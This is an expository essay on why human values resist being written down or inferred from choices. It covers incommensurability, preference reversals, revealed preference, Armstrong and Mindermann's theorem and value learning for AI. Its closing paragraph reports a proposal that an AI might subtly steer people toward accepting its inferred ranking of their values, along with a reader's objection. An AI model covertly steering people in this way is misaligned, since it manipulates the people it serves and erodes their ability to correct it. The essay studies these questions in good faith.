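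Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that people's use of moral words follows a pattern. Comparison with typical cases is a kind of pattern, and so is a shared response to dancing sons. But a pattern that nobody can state doesn't help the stranger. The difficulty may not be unique to values. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that more general factors can explain why evaluative words seem impossible to define in nonevaluative terms. Wittgenstein made a similar point about the word "game", which people use easily although they struggle to say what all games have in common.

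### Options that no single scale can rank

Sometimes the daughter may not have a definite ranking, though the discussion so far assumes that she has one and can't express it. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they can't be measured in a common unit, as with closeness to one's parents and independence from them.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a week with her parents and a week hiking alone, and after careful thought she considers neither better. If the two weeks were equal in value, adding a free train ticket to her parents' town would make that week better than the hiking week. But the ticket doesn't settle the choice for her, and it would be strange if it did. So she doesn't regard the two weeks as equal, and assigning each option a single number can't represent her judgment.

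The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded from cases like this that some options are incomparable. Ruth Chang disagrees. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative artist, and supposes that neither was more creative and that they weren't equally creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter she calls Talentlessi. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks one slight improvement can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Since "better", "worse" and "equal" don't describe how the two compare, she adds a fourth relation and says they are *on a par*.

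Critics such as John Broome suspect that "better" is merely vague, as "bald" is. A single hair doesn't seem to separate bald from not bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Chang's series may depend on the same vagueness. Or perhaps one of the daughter's two weeks would be better and she doesn't know which. On any of these views, an instruction that always picks one option as better would go beyond what she believes.

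Chang also thinks people can give themselves a new reason by committing to one of two options that are on a par. If the daughter decides to be someone who spends her summers with her parents, a list of her values that was complete last year won't include her new reason.

### Rankings that people construct when asked

People sometimes do give a definite ranking, but a different way of asking produces the opposite one. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets such as these:

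- The safer bet offers a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot offers a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The average returns are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose one bet from each of six pairs. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. For 127 students, or 73 percent, this happened in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Yet 144 students never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet, although carelessness would have produced errors in both directions.

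The usual explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by paying people according to their answers, but the reversals persisted.

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct preferences when answering a question instead of reporting ones they already had. The experiment doesn't quite prove this. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman attributed about two-thirds of such preference reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Those people may have preferred the safer bet all along and been bad at naming prices. Plott later suggested that people discover stable preferences with practice.

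People can practice making bets more easily than they can practice the choices that matter most in a family. The first time someone asks the daughter whether she would turn down a promotion to live near her aging parents, she may not have an answer yet, and the one she works out could depend on whether the question begins with her career or her mother's health. Expertise may not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgments, even when those people are professional philosophers.

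### Measuring values with a questionnaire

Psychologists avoid some of these difficulties by asking about values in general terms. The best-known survey is by Shalom Schwartz, who has tested it in dozens of countries. In one version, participants read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be polite, and rate how much each person is like them. Their answers give scores for ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

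Schwartz arranges these values in a circle. People who prioritize one value tend to prioritize its neighbors too, and to give lower priority to the values opposite it. Conformity, which includes honoring one's parents, is roughly opposite self-direction, which includes choosing one's own goals. So the daughter faces a common conflict in trying to get along with her father while being treated as an adult.

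People's value scores predict some behaviors better than others. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they acted on them, as reported by themselves or by people who knew them. The relation was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for values such as power and self-direction, and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains the weaker results, since even people who don't care about conformity tend to be polite to their boss. In an earlier experiment by Schwartz, students chose how to divide money with a partner. Those who valued benevolence were more cooperative and those who valued power were less so, with correlations between .3 and .4 in size. Each value therefore explained less than a sixth of the variation in that choice.

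The daughter's partner can learn from a questionnaire of this kind that she cares more about independence than most people do, but the stranger can't learn from it what to say about her brother's debts. Two women with identical scores could disagree about every case in the table.

### Learning values from cases

Adults teach children kindness without a code, by showing them what to do in a few situations and talking about why, and the children go on to handle new ones. McDowell says the teacher's examples come with an "and so on" that depends on the learner having caught on. The daughter's partner, after enough visits, could probably take her place at dinner without written instructions. But McDowell thinks such teaching relies on a common human nature and a shared way of life. It is less clear what a learner without these would pick up.

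In *Complexity of value* (2016), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no short program could state what people want from an AI. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of values, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and argues that these don't reduce to one another. A system built only to increase happiness might give people more freedom when that made them slightly happier, but with more power it would meet that goal better by keeping brains in a state of maximum pleasure.

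He then imagines a programmer explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person in a simulation whose friends aren't real. Like the daughter with her stranger, the programmer keeps having to add things that seemed too obvious to mention.

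Yudkowsky also claims that values can't be compressed into a simple principle. He points out that most long strings of data have no shorter description, but this is weak evidence about values, which are shaped by evolution and upbringing and so are unlikely to resemble random data. He further claims that value is fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of that life's value rather than 95 percent of it, for instance if the missing 50 bytes required someone to consciously experience that life.

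The AI researcher Katja Grace questioned this in 2019. She observed that someone who describes a face by hand may forget the nostrils, while a program that has learned from many pictures produces something much more like a face, even when it makes mistakes. She suggested that an AI could learn about human flourishing in the same way. Its errors might be much less damaging than leaving out consciousness, particularly if people could keep correcting them.

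Language models, which learn mainly from text, have strengthened her point. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people, and that specifying human values therefore looked easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. They replied that they had never doubted that an advanced AI could understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a system with the wrong goals can predict just as well as one with the right goals. Others answer that developers can also train a system on its conduct, penalizing bad behavior just as they penalize factual errors.

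Barnett's point about judgment matters here, whoever is right about goals. A good language model would very likely object to everything the stranger did in the table, although nobody gave it a rule about potatoes. So a learner can learn from examples much that people can't write down as rules. Yudkowsky warns that success on familiar moral problems may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, which is a reasonable worry about any learner, including a child.

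The source of the judgments also affects what such a learner acquires. People's verbal judgments reflect what they say, which can differ from what they do. These judgments include intentions that people will abandon and plausible reasons that had no influence on their actions, and they leave out motives that nobody admits. Collecting more judgments helps with random mistakes, but not with an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

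Suppose someone had tried to learn Huckleberry Finn's values by asking him about a hundred cases. Huck would have said, sincerely and fairly consistently, that anyone who finds an escaped slave ought to return him to his owner. When two armed men came looking for escaped slaves, a learner that had learned those answers would have told them Jim was on the raft, but Huck lied to protect him.

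## Why choices do not settle what a person values

Anyone who judged Huck by his actions instead of his answers would have understood him better. The daughter's partner, tired of hearing about good intentions, might ignore what she declared on Thursday and look only at how she behaves at dinner. Economists have used a version of this method since the 1930s.

### Preferences inferred from choices

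In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists stop speculating about satisfaction, which they can't observe, and start from what people buy. If a shopper takes a melon when she could have had a pineapple for the same money, she reveals that she prefers the melon. To be consistent, she must not take the pineapple on another day when the melon is available. If she never reverses a choice this way, and her choices among three or more options never form a cycle, an economist can rank her options without asking her anything.

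Revealed preferences have an advantage over stated ones because a choice usually requires giving something up. The daughter can say she values peace without giving anything up, but to keep the peace she has to hold back a retort.

Suppose her father asks about the degree on both evenings. On Friday she is calm and answers gently, and on Saturday she is angry and answers sharply. She could have given either answer on either evening, so by Samuelson's rule she prefers each answer to the other. People break the rule in the same way when their preferences reverse as a reward comes closer, or when they choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

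An economist could avoid the contradiction by describing the options more finely. A sharp answer while calm and a sharp answer while angry would then be different options, and a person could consistently want only the second. But with enough detail, every option is available only once, so nobody can learn anything about one choice from another.

### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to keep choice as the guide to a person's welfare while allowing that people choose inconsistently. They count one option as better for someone than another only if that person never chooses the second when both are available.

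This rule can't rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because under the rule a worse option is never chosen when a better one is available. That is impossible if walking away counts as one of the options. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks options theirs leaves unranked must sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

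The rule does not rank the daughter's two answers, because she sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. It would not rank them even if she had answered gently at 99 dinners out of 100. If she has never thrown her plate at her father, the rule ranks both answers as better for her than throwing it, which her partner already knew.

Bernheim and Rangel consider following whatever a person usually chooses, but it isn't clear what to count, and someone may choose best in a rare situation, for instance because it is the only time anyone has explained the options clearly. They also consider asking people which of their choices should count. But the daughter would answer on a calm day, so her answer would be one more calm choice and couldn't settle whether calm choices are a better guide than angry ones.

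They are more willing to disregard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they wanted a car to hit them. If the daughter misheard her father's question, her partner could disregard her choice on Saturday for the same reason. But if she heard it correctly and was furious, it is less clear that she misunderstood anything.

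The result also depends on how we classify her anger. Bernheim and Rangel treat some conditions, such as the order of dishes on a menu, as irrelevant to a person's welfare. They treat hunger as relevant because a hungry person benefits more from food. If anger is like menu order, her choices conflict and the rule can't rank them. If it is like hunger, "gentle when calm, sharp when angry" is a consistent pattern, and the sharp answer was better for her on Saturday.

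They suggest asking whether the condition would still matter if someone else made the choice for her. Anger seems to be of both kinds. Because she was angry on Saturday, she might have enjoyed hearing her brother tell their father off, but anger also narrowed what she considered when she chose for herself. Somebody has to decide how to treat her anger before her choices can count as evidence, and the choices alone can't settle that.

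### A rational person inside the inconsistent one

Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this amounts to imagining a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how such an agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

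In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median price of $7.12 to sell it. Others, who could choose either the mug or money, valued it at $3.12. Already having the mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this doesn't show which price is wrong. In another study, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, regardless of what time the snack would arrive. Being hungry today is a poor reason to choose a different snack for next week, but this doesn't show whether they should have chosen an apple or a Mars bar.

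Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of fruit and cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine a double who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If the double concluded that fruit was better, he would take the fruit. But he may know everything about both foods and still find that neither is better all things considered. He would then break no rule of reasoning by taking the one in front, as Joe does. If someone insisted that the double have a fixed preference, he might have to invent one, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

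Similarly, the daughter's partner could imagine her with perfect self-control. If she is convinced that peace matters more than answering back, she would keep quiet. But if she has never decided how much her father's respect matters compared with peace, she would still be undecided with perfect self-control.

The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are making a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever anyone thinks of them. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends correcting preferences more generally. He distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which concerns how people reason, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that only the procedural kind leads to positing an inner agent. His distinction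 makes the psychology more believable. But the daughter could make her attitudes fit together by caring less about either respect or peace, and consistency alone doesn't determine which it should be.

### Any motive can fit any behavior

Perhaps the partner simply needs more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record of behavior would not be enough. They use three terms:

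- A *policy*, π, specifies what a person does in every possible situation.
- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, which represents how much the person wants it.
- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain a person's behavior, described by a policy π, if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes this true. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R.

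The table applies this to a simplified daughter, who answers gently when calm and sharply when angry.

| Explanation | Reward for a gentle answer | Reward for a sharp answer | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted peace and failed on Saturday. | 1 | −1 | Picks the best action when calm and the worst when angry |
| She wanted a quarrel on Saturday and succeeded. | 1 when calm, 0 when angry | 0 when calm, 1 when angry | Always picks the best action |
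| She wanted nothing. | 0 | 0 | Gentle when calm and sharp when angry, whatever the rewards |
| She wanted a quarrel all weekend and failed on Friday. | −1 | 1 | Picks the worst action when calm and the best when angry |

Every row predicts the same behavior, so watching her at more dinners can't show which row is right. Her words don't help either, unless the partner assumes she is usually honest, because speaking is also behavior. Any of the four planners could account for her saying on Sunday that she never wanted a fight.

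Most people would reject the last two rows as silly, and scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the daughter's whole policy takes 1,000 characters. No explanation can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. But "she wanted nothing" needs only those 1,000 characters and a short instruction to ignore the rewards. An explanation that gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does is about as short.

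A believable explanation is probably longer, perhaps 1,300 characters. It has to specify how far anger distorts her choices, which remarks make her angry and how wine changes this, and separate all of that from what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that it is longer, since nobody has written one down, but they give good reasons to expect it. People disagree about which behavior is irrational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

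Simplicity also doesn't help us choose between the first and last rows of the table. If we reverse every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it receives, the description grows by only a few characters and the behavior stays the same. So someone who preferred simple explanations would probably choose "she wanted nothing" over the believable account, and would have almost no reason to prefer the believable account to its exact opposite.

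These mistakes could matter to anyone acting on the daughter's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever such a helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Since every reward function fits her behavior, the helper can't rule that one out.

### Why people can read one another anyway

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however strange, and let the observer see only behavior. An observer who could also look inside might do better. Someone who opened up a chess program might find one part that scores positions and another that searches for moves, which would be good evidence that its goal is to win. Brains don't come with labeled parts, but knowledge of how they work could still make some planners less plausible than others.

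The theorem also seems to conflict with everyday life. The daughter's mother, her partner and a waiter who overheard the quarrel would probably all reject the idea that she wanted nothing. In a later post, *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong accepts that people often work out what others want from their behavior, and that those others often agree. He explains that people evolved similar ways of interpreting one another, so two observers reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and that people interpret themselves in much the same way.

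People succeed in inferring what others value because they share assumptions that they did not get from observing behavior alone. They might assume that people usually get closer to what they want than they would by acting at random, or that someone who shouts and then cries has probably not achieved her aim. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior as well as what people are likely to want.

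One reader compared values to the files on a computer. People easily find their files once they agree on what counts as one, even though a physicist could predict everything the computer does without mentioning files. An argument like Armstrong's would seem to prove that the computer has no files, so the comparison is a good reason not to conclude that nobody has values. However, nobody designed the daughter to have a list of values the way engineers design computers to have files.

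Armstrong expects shared assumptions to fail in unusual situations and sometimes between cultures. He cites a 1984 study in which Americans tended to explain behavior by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. An American might conclude that the daughter is hostile, and an Indian might conclude that her father put her in an impossible position. They could agree that she wanted *something*, but that would not help them decide between these explanations.

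### Building known biases into the model

Researchers who want computers to infer what people want have to write such assumptions down. Many assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. In a common version, the odds of choosing one option over another equal *e* raised to the difference in their values. If the daughter answers sharply at eight dinners out of ten, the odds are 4 to 1. Since *e* to the power 1.4 is about 4, the inferred value of the sharp answer to her is about 1.4 units higher than that of the gentle one. Watching her at a thousand similar dinners would only make this estimate more precise.

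In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published a method for inferring preferences from choices that allows for specific biases, including false beliefs and an excessive preference for immediate rewards. In one example, a person walks past a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, then stops at another branch farther along. Someone who wanted a doughnut from the start would have stopped at the first shop, so the method can infer that the person intended to eat at the café and gave in when a doughnut was close. Another person takes a longer route that avoids the second shop, which suggests that they foresaw the temptation. People who judged such cases drew broadly similar conclusions.

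The method works because the researchers decide in advance which biases to consider. Suppose they add anger to the dinner example and assume that it makes a sharp answer 3 units more tempting without making it more valuable. The gentle answer is then 1.6 units better for the daughter, because 1.4 − 3 = −1.6. If anger adds only 1 unit of temptation, the sharp answer is still better by 0.4. Her behavior is the same in both cases, so the researchers need something else to set the number for anger, such as evidence about what she wants when she is calm and a reason to trust that evidence.

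In 2023 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a small error in a model of human behavior can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. They also identified conditions under which a better model of behavior guarantees better inferences. In 2024 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even mild errors, for example about how steeply someone discounts the future, can lead to very wrong conclusions about what that person wants.

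Another approach is to have a computer learn people's biases too. In 2019 Rohin Shah and his colleagues tried this with simulated people and found that learning the biases could help if the system started with either the assumption that people were close to rational or information about what some of them wanted. Both starting points are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though much weaker than a full list of biases.

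### What people click on

Social media companies observe far more choices than anyone's partner does, and many of them show people more of whatever keeps them reading, sharing or replying. In 2022 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argued that this can fail to please users even if the company sincerely wants to. In their model, an impulsive part of the user keeps scrolling whenever the next post is tempting enough. A reflective part considers whether the time is well spent, but the company sees only how long the user stays.

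Suppose a woman reads ten posts, each worth 1 unit to her, and then stops. The company makes the later posts more tempting, and she reads twenty more, each of which leaves her 0.6 units worse off through lost sleep and irritation. Her reading has tripled, but its value to her has fallen from 10 units to −2. She would have been better off without the service, and she may eventually delete it. Better posts would also have kept her reading longer, so the company can't tell from her reading time whether it has made the posts better or only more tempting.

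In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and her colleagues tested for such a difference on Twitter. They collected posts that the site's algorithm had chosen for about 800 users in 2023, along with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users which posts they wanted to see. Anger appeared in 62 percent of the political posts the algorithm chose, compared with 52 percent of the most recent political posts. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the recent ones.

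Overall, users did slightly prefer the algorithm's selection, so their clicks were some evidence of what they valued. What they said may also not have been fully accurate, since people may enjoy an angry post and be embarrassed to ask for more. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, angry posts became less common, but users might also have seen more posts that agreed with their own politics. The study therefore shows that clicks and stated preferences differ, but it does not show that people's values always match what they say.

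If the daughter reads angry posts about parents at midnight after the visit, a company that tracks her reading might show her more of them. But she may be reading them because she wants to feel less alone in her anger, because she can't sleep, or because she hopes to learn how other people made up with their fathers.

### Whether there are values behind behavior to find

All these methods assume that people have values for an observer to infer. In 2019 Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on the risks of AI, argued that human values are useful descriptions of behavior rather than things in the brain that produce it. He pointed out that nobody has found a part of the brain that stores them, and that people seldom consult a list of goals when they act. He added that opposed desires can cancel out. Someone who wants cake as badly as they want to diet may do nothing, and an observer would see neither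 desire.

Turchin relied heavily on evidence that situations affect behavior more than character does. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent helped him, compared with 10 percent of those in a hurry. Turchin also cited an estimate that a person's traits or past behavior correlate at no more than about .3 with what they do in a new situation.

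This evidence shows that values predict single acts poorly, not that people lack values. A student who hurried past may have cared about the man and also about the people waiting for the talk, or may have been too preoccupied to see that he needed help. The psychologist Seymour Epstein pointed out in 1979 that behavior becomes much more predictable when researchers average it over many occasions. If any two acts correlate at .3, the averages of two sets of ten acts correlate at about .81. A value also has authority for a person, and it can keep that authority even when anger is the stronger motive.

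In his reply, Armstrong agrees with Turchin that people have no complete and consistent set of preferences waiting for an AI to discover, but proposes that one could be built. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* says he would build it from *partial preferences*, simple judgments that one thing is better than another, each tied to how the person was picturing the situation. For instance, the daughter prefers to stay silent when she imagines her mother's face, and to speak up when she imagines another ten years of the same question. She may also have preferences about her preferences, such as wishing that she cared less about winning. Armstrong would use these preferences about preferences to adjust the others before combining them all into a single ranking.

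Turchin objected that some preferences don't exist until someone asks about them. He has no preference between tea and coffee until someone offers them, and the one he then forms depends on how they put the question. Armstrong answered that people usually have something more general to go on, such as their tastes, a liking for pleasure, or a view about how to handle future choices. That is plausible for drinks, but harder to apply to the daughter if she has never considered how much peace she would give up for her father's respect.

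Turchin said he was impressed but not convinced. Other theories of the mind would divide it differently and produce different rankings, each consistent, and he wanted some way to test which was right. Armstrong can't offer a test against the person's real preferences, because he doesn't think there is a finished set to compare the result with. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019), he regards "this person has these preferences" as an interpretation that people choose for some purpose, not as a fact about the world. He aims for a ranking that is good enough and that avoids outcomes nearly everyone would recognize as terrible.

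He also expects people to resist the result, since few would like a machine to tell them what they really want. He suggests that if the ranking seemed safe, the AI might subtly steer people toward accepting it. One reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the ranking instead, and warned that those who discovered the steering would trust it less. The daughter would have good reason to agree with the reader. If she has yet to work out part of what she values, a helper who steers her toward a finished list would be deciding that part for her.
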